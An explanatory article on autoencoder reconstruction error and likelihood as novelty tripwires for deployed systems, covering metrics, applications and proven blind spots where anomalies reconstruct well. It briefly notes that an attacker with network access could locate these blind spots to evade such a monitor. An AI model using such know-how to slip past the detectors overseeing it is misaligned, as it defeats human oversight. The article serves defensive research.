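# Reconstruction Error and Likelihood as Novelty Tripwires for Deployed AI Systems

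## What a novelty tripwire is and the argument for using one

A novelty tripwire is an automatic check that raises an alarm when an input to a deployed system, or an action by that system, looks unlike a chosen set of examples. The check runs beside the system it protects. It gives each input a single number, a novelty score, and sounds the alarm when that number crosses a threshold. In much of the research the number is either a reconstruction error, which measures how badly a neural network rebuilds the input after compressing it, or a likelihood, which measures how probable the input is under a statistical model. (AI companies also use "tripwire" for a level of capability at which extra safeguards come into force, which is a different thing.)

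A trained network returns an answer to any input of the right format, whether or not the input resembles its training data. A classifier built to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed this problem for industry, where it was hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. He proposed estimating how densely the training data fill each region of the input space and rejecting new inputs that land where the density is low, and he tried the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the first proposal of this kind. Networks that reproduce their own input had been used to compress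 images and speech, and by the early 2000s researchers were using the error in their reproductions to pick out outliers.

### Reference data and the two scores

An input is novel only relative to a detector's reference distribution, the data that count as normal for that detector. An input from that distribution is in-distribution, and any other is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Engineers have only a finite sample of the distribution, such as a month of network traffic or ten thousand photographs of undamaged products. *Out of distribution data*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, describes two kinds of OOD input. Some are damaged versions of something familiar, like a scratched product or a noisy sensor reading. Others are undamaged examples of something absent from the training data, like a person walking when the training data contained only runners.

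An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder turns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into a much shorter list called the code. The decoder turns the code back into a list $\hat{x}$ of the original length. The space of all possible codes is the latent space. Training adjusts both halves so that $\hat{x}$ matches $x$ as closely as possible across the training data. The reconstruction error is the distance that remains, usually the mean squared difference:

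$$E(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_j-\hat{x}_j\right)^2$$

If a model reconstructs the input (2, 4, 6) as (2, 5, 4), its mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.67.

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, give the usual argument for why reconstruction error should track novelty. The code is smaller than the input, so training forces the network towards an efficient description of its training data. That description isn't fitted to anomalies, so the network will probably reconstruct them poorly.

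A density model instead learns to assign a probability density $p(x)$ to every possible input, high where the training data cluster and low elsewhere. This density is the input's likelihood. Densities over thousands of values become extremely large or small, so researchers work with logarithms. They often use $-\log p(x)$ as the novelty score, so that a higher score means a stranger input, as with reconstruction error. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes the expectation that a model which approximates the true distribution well enough will give OOD inputs a low likelihood.

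The variational autoencoder belongs to both families. Its encoder maps each input to a distribution over codes, with a mean and a variance, whereas an ordinary autoencoder maps it to a single code. Training also pushes these distributions towards a standard normal distribution. The trained network gives both a reconstruction and a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. Škvára and colleagues score inputs by the reconstruction, while DataEval uses the bound.

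### A detector from training to alarm

Suppose a company wants a tripwire for a camera system and has 100,000 images from ordinary operation. Its engineers train an autoencoder on 90,000 of them, then run the other 10,000 through it and record the reconstruction error for each. They use held-out images because a network tends to reconstruct its own training images a little better than new ones, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the held-out errors, which leaves 100 of the 10,000 images above it. Once the detector is deployed, every new image passes through the autoencoder, and an error above the threshold triggers a response the company has chosen in advance, such as discarding the image, handing it to a person, switching to a safer mode or stopping the system.

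This recipe needs no examples of anomalies, which is a major advantage because nobody can collect unforeseen anomalies in advance. But the 1% describes normal data only. It determines how often the alarm will sound on ordinary inputs, as long as those inputs stay the same, but not how many anomalies the detector will catch. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), an autoencoder with a threshold at the 95th percentile flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples, which is the 5% it would have flagged whatever the samples contained.

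Engineers who have examples of anomalies, or can simulate them, can use them to set the threshold. *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (Harilal, Park and Paulini, 2024) does this for CMS, one of the large detectors at the CERN particle collider. The calorimeter has 75,848 crystals, and parts of it sometimes go dead or become overactive. About every 23 seconds, an autoencoder receives a map of activity across the crystals. It was trained only on maps from data that CMS had certified as good. The software compares each map with its reconstruction to get an error for every "tower", a small block of crystals. It divides that error by the tower's usual activity, because the same fault produces a larger error in a busy region. It then multiplies together the error maps from three successive intervals, so that lasting faults stand out from random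 fluctuations.

To set the threshold, the team planted artificial faults in good maps and chose the value that 99% of the faulty towers exceeded. In the test with a single dead tower in the calorimeter's central barrel, the two corrections reduced the share of flagged towers that were actually good from 51% to 4.1%. The monitor went live for the barrel in 2022 and for the two ends of the detector in 2023, and its plots were added to those that a person on shift watches in the control room. On data from 2018, it marked a group of faulty towers that the older software's summary plots had missed at the time.

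### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers need inputs they already know to be normal or novel. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share that raise an alarm among the cases one wants to catch. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both, so a figure for one means little without the other.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. *MorphSNN* (2026) describes it more plainly as the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Because AUROC covers all thresholds at once, it is useful for comparing methods but less useful for deciding whether to deploy one. A live tripwire runs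 at a single threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that threshold.

Many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but the term has two opposite meanings. *MorphSNN* counts OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones.

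The same FPR95 figure describes different performance depending on which class is the positive one. Suppose a test has 1,000 normal and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the reported FPR95 is 20%. If OOD inputs are the positives, the detector catches 950 of them and raises 200 false alarms. If normal inputs are the positives, it catches 800 OOD inputs and raises 50 false alarms. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, point out that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. They add a subscript to the term to show which class is positive, but not everyone has adopted this practice.

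### Where such detectors are in use

Factory inspection suits the method because good products are plentiful and defective ones are rare. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, built a detector for a machine that checks plastic vials of liquid at the end of a pharmaceutical production line. They assembled 2.8 million image patches of good vials for training and validation. A single suspicious patch is enough to reject a strip of five vials, and a heatmap shows the operator where the photograph and its reconstruction differ. On a test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, accuracy was 96.4% under the client's acceptance rule, which requires the right verdict in at least seven passes out of ten. As at CERN, the threshold came from data that included known faults.

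In medicine, the reference data are scans of healthy people. Frotscher (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, compared detectors trained on nearly 3,000 healthy brain scans of each of two common types and found that reconstruction-based methods outlined lesions best. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) explains that the rebuilt image is in effect a picture of the same patient's brain without the disease, which a clinician can compare with the real scan. The same review warns that detection can degrade significantly if even 3% of the supposedly healthy training scans are diseased.

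Network security uses the same design, with harmless traffic as the reference. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) puts an autoencoder behind a first layer of defence to catch attacks that the first layer misses. It flags any traffic whose reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on validation data.

Particle physicists use novelty scores to decide which collisions to record. Collisions at CERN occur 40 million times a second, and an event that the hardware rejects cannot be recovered. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that two anomaly detectors in the first-stage filter of CMS selected more than four billion events for storage during 2024. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that one of the two has since switched to squared reconstruction error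 as its score, and the neighbouring ATLAS experiment has begun running its own anomaly filter at a reduced rate. Physicists have not yet searched the stored CMS events for signs of new physics.

In *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, Suzuki (2026) trained ten autoencoders, each on 2,000 spectra from a sky survey, to compress the 4,563 brightness values of a star's spectrum into ten numbers. Suzuki then ran 6,522 spectra through all ten networks, listed the five worst reconstructions from each, and looked more closely at four objects that recurred in these lists. Two were carbon stars, whose carbon-bearing molecules leave strong bands in the spectrum. The third was a giant star in a short, late stage of its life and among the reddest in the collection. The fourth was a common red dwarf with a bump in its spectrum that most likely came from the instrument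 or the data processing.

No one had given the networks a description of a carbon star or a faulty spectrum. Suzuki set no alarm threshold, but one would fall near 0.001, since 99% of the spectra had errors below about that level and the worst reconstructions had errors two to three times as large. The method did not always work. Several of the ten networks rebuilt one of the carbon stars fairly well, probably because the training data held a few weaker examples of the same features.

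### The argument in five premises

An astronomer wants odd stars for their own sake. Someone who puts a tripwire on a deployed AI system wants protection from the system's failures, and that takes a longer argument. It has five premises:

1. Unfamiliar inputs score worse than familiar ones, with a higher reconstruction error or a lower likelihood.
2. There is a definite reference distribution, so that "unfamiliar" has a settled meaning for the system in question.
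3. The inputs on which the system fails or does harm are among the unfamiliar ones.
4. Some threshold catches enough of those inputs with few false alarms.
5. After an alarm, a person or a machine can still do something useful in time.

All five look reasonable on the vial line. The model reconstructs most defects badly. The product has one fixed shape, and the manufacturer can photograph as many good samples as it likes. The aim is to keep defective vials from reaching patients, and a defect is by definition a departure from the good samples. Engineers can use known defects to find a workable threshold, and the machine can reject the strip before it reaches packaging.

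The premises are separate claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. A high AUROC on a benchmark bears on premise 1 and partly on premise 4, but not on premise 3, which concerns the protected system more than the detector. Bishop's paper already examined that link between the novelty of an input and the reliability of the network's output. If a system gives a harmful answer to an ordinary input, even a perfect novelty score will raise no alarm. Premises 4 and 5 also depend on the setting, because what counts as "enough", "few" and "in time" changes with whether a false alarm wastes a strip of vials or stops a vehicle on a motorway.

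Premise 1 can fail for both scores, though it may seem obvious. Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed this for reconstruction error in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed it for likelihood in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

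## Why an autoencoder can reconstruct inputs it has never seen

Premise 1 makes two demands on a reconstruction score. The autoencoder has to rebuild familiar inputs well, and it has to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Training works only on the first. It minimises the average reconstruction error over the $m$ training examples,

$$L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E(x_i),$$

and an input outside the training set has no term in that sum. The loss is the same whether the network copies such an input perfectly or turns it into noise.

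The small code is supposed to stop an autoencoder from accurately reconstructing inputs unlike its training data, and often it does. But a code that represents normal data compactly may also represent many other kinds of input.

In a novelty detector, reconstruction error should ideally rise as the density of the training data falls, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), a particle physics paper. Density models have a constraint that encourages similar behavior, though they can also fail on novel inputs. Their total probability must equal 1, so a model that assigns more of it to the training data has less for everything else. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that an ordinary autoencoder has no such constraint. It can have a low error on any number of inputs outside the training data without increasing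 its training loss.

An autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct inputs unlike its training data, which researchers have called "outlier reconstruction". In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, successfully rebuilt plain black images, fragments of digits and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. It failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt.

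### Linear autoencoders have zero error at any distance

In the simplest autoencoders, one can prove that the failure occurs and calculate where. One of these is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $d$ directions along which a dataset varies most and describes each point by its $d$ coordinates along them. If the data have a mean of zero and each point $x$ is a row of $n$ values, the directions form the columns of an $n \times d$ matrix $V$. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1, so $V^TV=I$, the identity matrix. Encoding $x$ gives $xV$, and decoding that gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}=xVV^T$.

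Bouman and Heskes revisit a proof that goes back to work by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp in 1988. Take any point $a$ in the subspace that the $d$ directions span. It has the form $a=cV^T$ for some list $c$ of $d$ numbers, and its reconstruction is

$$\hat{a}=aVV^T=cV^TVV^T=cV^T=a.$$

The error is exactly zero. The proof holds for arbitrarily large $c$, so $a$ can be arbitrarily far from every training example.

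A linear autoencoder has the same problem. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that its best solution uses the same subspace as PCA. The encoder's weights are $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder's are $C^{-1}V^T$. Their product is again $VV^T$, so the rest of the proof still applies. Extra linear layers don't change this, since they multiply out to a single layer. Bouman and Heskes also show that constant terms in the layers only move the subspace so that it passes through the mean of the data.

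A small example shows what this does to a detector. Suppose normal points lie close to the line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The autoencoder replaces both coordinates of a point by their average, which moves the point to the nearest place on the line. The mean squared error works out as

$$E(x)=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

| Point | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
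| (0.9, 1.1), a normal point | (1, 1) | 0.01 |
| (1, −1), an anomaly close to the data | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (100, 100), an anomaly far from the data | (100, 100) | 0 |

A threshold of 0.05 catches (1, −1) but misses (100, 100), which lies about 140 units beyond the end of the normal data and scores as even more normal than the normal point. The detector measures whether the two coordinates agree and ignores how large they are. If the coordinates were readings from two thermometers in one room, the detector would flag a broken thermometer but miss a fire that heated both.

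### Extrapolation and interpolation in nonlinear networks

Autoencoders used in practice are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network acts as a linear map plus a constant.

Bouman and Heskes argue that this brings back the linear failure, because beyond the edge of the training data there may be directions in which no further unit switches on or off, however far one goes. They work this out for data on a diagonal line like the one above, where a simple ReLU autoencoder reconstructs points arbitrarily far along the diagonal. For more complicated data, they offer it as an intuition and test it by experiment. They add that the encoder and decoder may not match exactly outside the data, in which case the error eventually grows with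 distance.

Their experiments used two-dimensional data so they could plot the error at every point of the plane. One dataset was a round cluster of 100 points. A ReLU autoencoder that compressed each point to one number reconstructed points in a region well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower error than across much of the cluster itself. With data scattered around a curve, the regions of low error outside the data were even larger. They tried a deeper network to follow the curve better, but these regions remained.

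Sigmoid units work better far from the data because their output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, which makes distant points hard to reconstruct. With a single cluster, the low-error region ended where the data did. But with two clusters, a band of low error appeared in the empty space between them. A substantial part of this band had lower errors than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all of them. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train, which is one reason engineers have largely abandoned them.

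Linear autoencoders also reconstruct points between clusters, and they cannot avoid doing so. Suppose one group of normal points lies along the first axis of a three-dimensional space and another along the second. A linear map that reproduces (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must also reproduce their sum, (1, 1, 0), which belongs to neither group. It must also reproduce every other point in the plane that contains the two axes. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, prove the general result that if a linear autoencoder's outputs cover several subspaces, they must cover everything those subspaces jointly span.

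They checked this on toy data with two normal groups and anomalies in the plane between them. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code had an average error of 0.143 on normal test points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. A ReLU autoencoder with a code of the same size had average errors of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 1.000. So a nonlinear network can reconstruct points in the gap between clusters poorly, though the loss doesn't require it to.

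### Generated digits and real digits

Bouman and Heskes then looked for these failures in images. They chose a few MNIST digits as the normal class and trained a convolutional autoencoder, which slides small filters across an image, on those digits alone. The network compressed each image to two numbers, so its latent space could be plotted in two dimensions. They decoded a grid of points from this space into images, ran each image back through the autoencoder and recorded the error. They also plotted the codes of the training images, which made it easy to spot low errors where there were no training data.

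With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, one such place lay near the point (−4.2, −5.2). The image decoded from it shares some features with the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. Any threshold that accepts even one training image would therefore also accept this non-digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these errors are presumably totals over an image, not averages.

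When the normal digits were 0 and 1, a small spot of low reconstruction error appeared on the border between the two classes. The image decoded from that spot mixes features of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

The same map had another low-error region at the edge of the 1s, where there were few training codes. Images from this region were 1s drawn on a diagonal, which are uncommon but valid, so a detector should accept them. An autoencoder that never generalised beyond its training images would raise false alarms on slanted digits. Engineers therefore want some generalisation, but they can't control through the loss where it stops.

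These anomalies are arguably artificial, because Bouman and Heskes searched for them deliberately and produced them with the autoencoder's own decoder, whose outputs are more likely than most images to be ones the network can rebuild. The experiments show that blind spots exist, and an attacker with access to the network could find them in the same way. But they do not measure how often an ordinary unfamiliar image falls into one.

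Yamaç and colleagues provide better evidence on that, because they tested real digits. They again treated 4, 5 and 7 as normal, and set the thresholds of a two-score detector so that it would flag about 5% of normal images overall. One of the scores, image reconstruction error, flagged 97% of the 2s, 95% of the 0s and 88% of the 8s on its own, but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. The model already included one of the team's remedies. Presumably the strokes of a 1 are too much like parts of a 4 or a 7, and a 9 differs from a 4 by only a few pixels.

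A single summary figure can hide this. When the team reproduced Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder with a two-number code, its AUROC across all the abnormal digits was 0.866, which looks respectable. The choice of normal digits also made a large difference. A version with a nine-number code scored 0.910 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were normal, but only 0.704 when 1, 3 and 7 were the anomalies and the other seven digits were normal.

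### Why testing on normal data does not reveal the failure

An autoencoder's blind spots can change even when its design stays the same. Bouman and Heskes found that they depended on which digits were treated as normal and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In some runs, a low-error region disappeared after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and returned after the next.

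Two engineers could therefore follow the same recipe on the same data and end up with one detector that has a serious blind spot and one that does not. The recipe only lets them compare errors on held-out normal data, which might look equally good, so without anomalies to test on they cannot tell which detector to trust. I would take this more seriously than the generated digits themselves, because engineers can guard against a blind spot they know about, but the next routine retraining may introduce this one.

 

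Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before deployment. A grid search is enough for a two-number code, and for larger codes they suggest using optimisation to find low-error images. This helps, but a person still has to judge whether each image found is a slanted 1 or a non-digit.

### The dispute over the "identical shortcut"

Researchers disagree about why autoencoders rebuild anomalies. One popular explanation is that the network stops summarising its inputs and learns to copy them. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". The team wanted a single detector for all 15 product categories in MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial defects. Their networks rebuilt features that an existing image network had extracted from each photograph, and they measured detection every ten epochs.

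The reconstruction error on normal samples kept falling throughout training, but detection improved for a while and then dropped severely. The team illustrates the cause with a single layer, $y=xw+b$. Training pushes $y$ towards $x$, and an easy way to get there is for $w$ to become the identity matrix and $b$ to become zero. The layer then copies anomalies as accurately as normal samples.

Variety in the normal data made the problem worse. When You et al. trained a separate network for each of the 15 categories, detection kept improving as the error fell. A single network for all 15 reached a lower error but detected defects much less well. They suggest that modelling 15 categories jointly is hard, and that copying the input is a far easier way to reduce the loss. They also point out that their check every ten epochs is impractical in real use because it needs anomalies. Without anomalies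 to test on, an engineer would not know when to stop training.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call the shortcut explanation erroneous because it overlooks the size of the code. Their proof concerns the narrowest part of the network, where one layer reduces $D$ numbers to $d$ and the next expands them to $D$ again. To copy every input, the two weight matrices must satisfy

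$$W_1W_2=I_{D\times D}.$$

That is $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, and they conclude that no solution exists when $d<D/2$. Copying every input is in fact impossible under the weaker condition $d<D$, because the product $W_1W_2$ has rank at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$.

The proof is sound for networks with a narrow code, but it does not apply to the one-layer example of You and colleagues, which has no narrow part. More importantly, a network that cannot copy everything may still copy a particular anomaly. The autoencoder in the thermometer example, whose code is half the size of its input, cannot copy (1, −1) but copies (100, 100) perfectly. Cai and colleagues observe that networks too narrow for the shortcut still reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to generalisation. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to settle this question. Their code is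 far too small for the shortcut, but the network still reconstructed the non-digit. The earlier example of an autoencoder that failed on a shirt but rebuilt Omniglot characters also suggests that the shortcut is not the only cause.

*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) reports that autoencoders without a bottleneck did not copy every input, although they could have. Yong and Brintrup removed the bottleneck either by making the code at least as large as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry information around the code straight to the decoder. With CIFAR photographs as normal data and SVHN house numbers as anomalies, the best network without a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.696 for the best one with a bottleneck.

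Yong and Brintrup's detailed results suggest that the skip connections produced the improvement. Enlarging the code alone gave 0.699, almost no improvement. Skip connections did not help on every task. With clothing images as normal and MNIST digits as anomalies, adding them to an ordinary autoencoder lowered its AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912. Yong and Brintrup suggest that nonlinearity and the randomness of training keep the networks from learning to copy their inputs, but they do not prove it.

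Copying is therefore one possible cause of the failure, and is most plausible for wide networks and varied data. The failure can also occur without copying, and a small code does not guarantee that it won't. Preventing copying also remains an open problem. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that existing methods that add noise to disrupt copying have limited effect on complex medical and industrial datasets.

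### A learned range that is too broad or too narrow

An autoencoder's learned range is the set of all outputs it can produce. It can reproduce any input in this range exactly if the encoder picks the right code, but an input outside the range always has some error. Ideally, the range would contain the normal data and nothing else.

Yamaç and colleagues describe two opposite departures from this ideal. They suppose that the normal data form several groups, and that each group looks flat at close range, like a small patch of a curved surface. They can then treat each group locally as a subspace $S_i$ and compare three sets:

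- the union $U$, which contains the points that belong to at least one group
- the join $V$, which contains everything the groups jointly span, including the space between them
- the meet $W$, which contains only what all the groups share.

The meet lies inside the union and the union lies inside the join. A larger set is never further away than a smaller set inside it, so for any input $s$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(s,V)\le \mathrm{dist}(s,U)\le \mathrm{dist}(s,W).$$

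If the learned range spreads from the union towards the join, the network reconstructs anomalies between the groups more accurately and the detector misses them, a failure the team calls "join blindness". If the range shrinks towards the meet, the network discards whatever distinguishes each group, so normal inputs have reconstruction errors and cause false alarms. The team calls this "meet preference". The inequality applies strictly to reconstruction errors only when a network maps each input to the nearest point in its range. Ordinary autoencoders need not do that, so the geometry can suggest how they will behave but can't guarantee it.

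A network with too small a code can reduce its average error more by encoding what the groups share. With ten equally common groups, a shared direction varies in all of the data, while a direction specific to one group varies in only a tenth of it. Under the simplifying assumptions of the team's proof, a linear autoencoder with limited room keeps the shared directions first, unless the specific ones vary more than ten times as much within their own group. In the toy experiment with two groups, cutting the linear autoencoder's code from two numbers to one raised the average error on normal points from 0.143 to 1.386. Anomalies averaged 1.435, and the AUROC was 0.422.

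Both failures appear in medical images. Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on healthy chest X-rays and on brain MRI slices without tumours, and changed only the number of values in the code. Their AUROC figures, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Size of code | Chest X-rays with lung opacities | Brain MRI slices with tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
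| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

The best code for the X-rays had 4 values, which was clearly too few for the MRI slices. Cai and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among healthy MRI slices. With a one-value code, the MRI detector did worse than guessing because slices with tumours tended to have lower errors than healthy ones.

In their theory, a code of the right size carries all the information in a normal image and none of the extra information in a lesion. Nobody has a method for measuring that information in advance. They found the best sizes by testing on images with known disease, an approach they call undesirable. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparative study of medical detectors, likewise found that adjusting the code size was the most effective control and that existing methods still choose the size from test results. This is a serious gap for a tripwire that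 has to catch unforeseen anomalies.

### When anomalies are easier to reconstruct than normal data

In the cases so far, most anomalies were no easier to rebuild than normal data. Yamaç and colleagues report a case in which the whole ordering reversed. They treated sharp photographs as normal and degraded ones as anomalies. One test used 200 video frames, each in a sharp version and at five levels of motion blur.

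A variational autoencoder's reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.59 decibels on the sharp frames and 37.01 on the most blurred ones. A higher ratio means a smaller error, and an extra 10 decibels means a mean squared error one tenth as large, so the model's typical error was nearly nine times smaller on the anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.035, an almost complete reversal of the intended ranking. The detector also got worse as the anomaly became more obvious, with an AUROC of 0.355 at the mildest blur that fell at every level after that.

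This autoencoder loses fine detail when it compresses an image, and a sharp photograph has much more of that detail than a blurred one. The reconstruction error therefore depends on how hard an image is to compress as well as on how unfamiliar it is, and here the first effect overwhelmed the second.

The variational autoencoder in this experiment came ready-made from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the team did not train it on their sharp photographs. The result shows that a reconstruction score can reverse, but not that the score of a detector trained only on sharp images would reverse to the same degree.

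The team trained an ordinary autoencoder on 8,693 clean images, and it failed differently. Its code was three quarters the size of the input, so it had to compress very little. It reconstructed both sharp and blurred images almost perfectly, averaging 63.04 decibels on the sharp frames and 62.72 on the most blurred ones, so its reconstruction error barely distinguished them, with an AUROC of 0.572.

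Reversing the variational autoencoder's score, so that low errors count as suspicious, would not solve the problem. The detector would then catch the blurred frames but miss photographs with added random noise, because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. With the usual score, the same network had an AUROC of 0.998 on 24 of these noisy photographs.

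## Ways to limit what an autoencoder can reconstruct

The ordinary training loss does not measure how an autoencoder handles unfamiliar inputs, so any fix has to add something, such as a second score, a restricted decoder or synthetic anomalies. Most fixes also assume something about how anomalies differ from normal data. For a tripwire, this assumption matters as much as the benchmark result, because nobody can test it on anomalies that have not yet occurred.

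### Distance in latent space

An anomaly that reconstructs well may still have an unusual code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore added a second score for how far an input's code $z$ lies from the codes of the training data:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where normal codes vary little. The team divided the distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on normal validation images, so that neither would dominate, and then added the two.

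In the thermometer example, the code is the average of the two readings. If normal codes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the point (100, 100) lies about 173 standard deviations from their mean, so the new score detects the fire that the reconstruction error missed. But the broken thermometer at (1, −1) has a code of 0, which is the mean. An anomaly can have the same code as normal data, and then no distance between codes will separate the two.

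The sum still catches (1, −1), because that point's reconstruction error is large. More generally, *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) explains that a good decoder turns any normal code into a normal output, so an anomaly with a normal code should be reconstructed as something different. Reconstruction error can therefore detect anomalies that latent distance misses, unless they are already close to their reconstructions.

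Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time. At the code size where plain reconstruction error performed best, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 when the normal digit was 8, but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 when it was 5.

The combined score was also less sensitive to the size of the code. With 2 as the normal digit and a 64-number code, the AUROC was 0.696 for reconstruction error alone and 0.937 for the combination. (With codes of 512 numbers or more, the combination did worse.)

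The method treats the normal codes as a single cloud. If they form two clusters, their mean may fall in the gap between them, and an anomaly in that gap would then look especially normal. Denouden and colleagues left detectors for several normal classes to future work.

### Rebuilding from stored patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, restricted the decoder instead. Their network, MemAE, has a memory of $N$ codes $m_1,\dots,m_N$ that it learns from normal data. The encoder's output goes no further than the memory, where it serves as a query. The network gives each stored code a weight $w_i$ according to its similarity to the query, and the decoder receives only the weighted average:

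$$\hat{z}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,m_i$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the average can't leave the region that the stored codes enclose. This prevents extrapolation in latent space, however far away the query is. It does less to prevent interpolation, since a mixture of two stored codes can lie in the gap between two normal groups.

Gong and colleagues recognised that an anomaly might reconstruct well from a mixture of many stored codes. Their method produces such mixtures by default because its similarity measure runs only from −1 to 1. Under their weighting formula, no code in a memory of 100 can therefore receive more than about 7% of the weight. To counter this, they set every weight below a small cutoff to zero, rescale the rest, and penalise evenly spread weights during training.

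Normal inputs are also reconstructed less accurately, because they have to be rebuilt from the same few stored patterns. The reconstruction of an uncommon but valid input, like a slanted 1, will presumably lose whatever makes the input unusual, which may set off a false alarm. *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported stored patterns of much higher quality than those from earlier memory methods, but noted that there was no clear theoretical explanation of why memory helps.

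Newer detectors outperform MemAE. In a 2026 comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, MemAE averaged an AUROC of 0.585 on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. Differences in network design and training probably explain part of the gap.

### Raising the error on the model's own samples

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues gives reconstruction error the constraint that density models have. It turns the error $E(x)$ into a probability density:

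$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega},\qquad \Omega=\int e^{-E(x)/T}\,dx$$

$T$ is a constant, and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal 1. Training maximises the likelihood of the data by minimising the average of $E(x)/T$ plus $\log\Omega$. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows as the network reconstructs more of the input space well, so the objective now penalises low error outside the training data.

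Nobody can compute $\Omega$ directly for images, but training needs only its gradient. Each step lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density, which is highest where the error is low. If the network reconstructs some inputs well even though they are unlike the training data, the sampler should eventually find them, and training then raises their error. When the model's density matches the data, the two effects cancel.

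This method assumes nothing about what anomalies look like, but it relies on the sampler to find the blind spots. Samplers move through the input space in small random steps towards higher density, and engineers can run only a few steps per training round. If the steps start from training examples, they never reach a distant blind spot. If they continue from the previous round's samples, they can bunch together and cover only some of the low-error regions. Yoon and colleagues start them from the decoder's outputs, where the error is usually low. Bouman and Heskes later found their non-digit in a similar way.

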